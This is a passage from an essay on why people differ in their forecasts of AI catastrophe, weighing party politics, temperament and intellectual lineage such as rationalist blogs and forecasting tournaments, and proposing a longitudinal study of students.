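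Party politics doesn't yet explain much about the public's views on AI. In the Politico poll of September 2026, Trump's and Harris's voters were equally likely to call destruction by AI almost certain. Party politics explains more about the views of officials, who need to please the president. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts could become disagreements about identity, and the White House's campaign against effective altruism seems likely to cause this.

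Temperament is a plausible explanation for what people believe about AI, but it is almost untested. The sceptics in the forecasting project met deadlines more often and took longer over each question, so the institute wondered whether they were more conscientious. Early readers of its report guessed that the worried group were more open to new experiences. Both are impressions of just 22 people. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the theory easily, because he was about as certain in 1998 that superintelligence should come soon as he is now that it will kill everyone. His temperament may explain his certainty, but it can't easily explain both conclusions.

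Lineage probably shapes what people count as a good argument more than it hands down conclusions. The rationalist blogs trained readers to follow a chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion, while forecasting tournaments reward people who start from how often something has happened before. A reader commenting on the institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their background. Another thought this was probably right, but wondered whether LessWrong had also made people more optimistic about the power of argument. Both could be true. But Robin Hanson helped found the first of the rationalist blogs and still argued from economic history, so even this way of reasoning did not pass to everyone.

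A researcher could test this properly by asking students what they believe about AI before they join a reading group, a forecasting team or a start-up, and again several years later. Differences between the groups at the start would suggest that people choose a tradition that suits what they already believe. If the groups started with similar beliefs and later diverged, people may have changed their minds because of the tradition they joined, but the researcher would still have to rule out the effect of salary.
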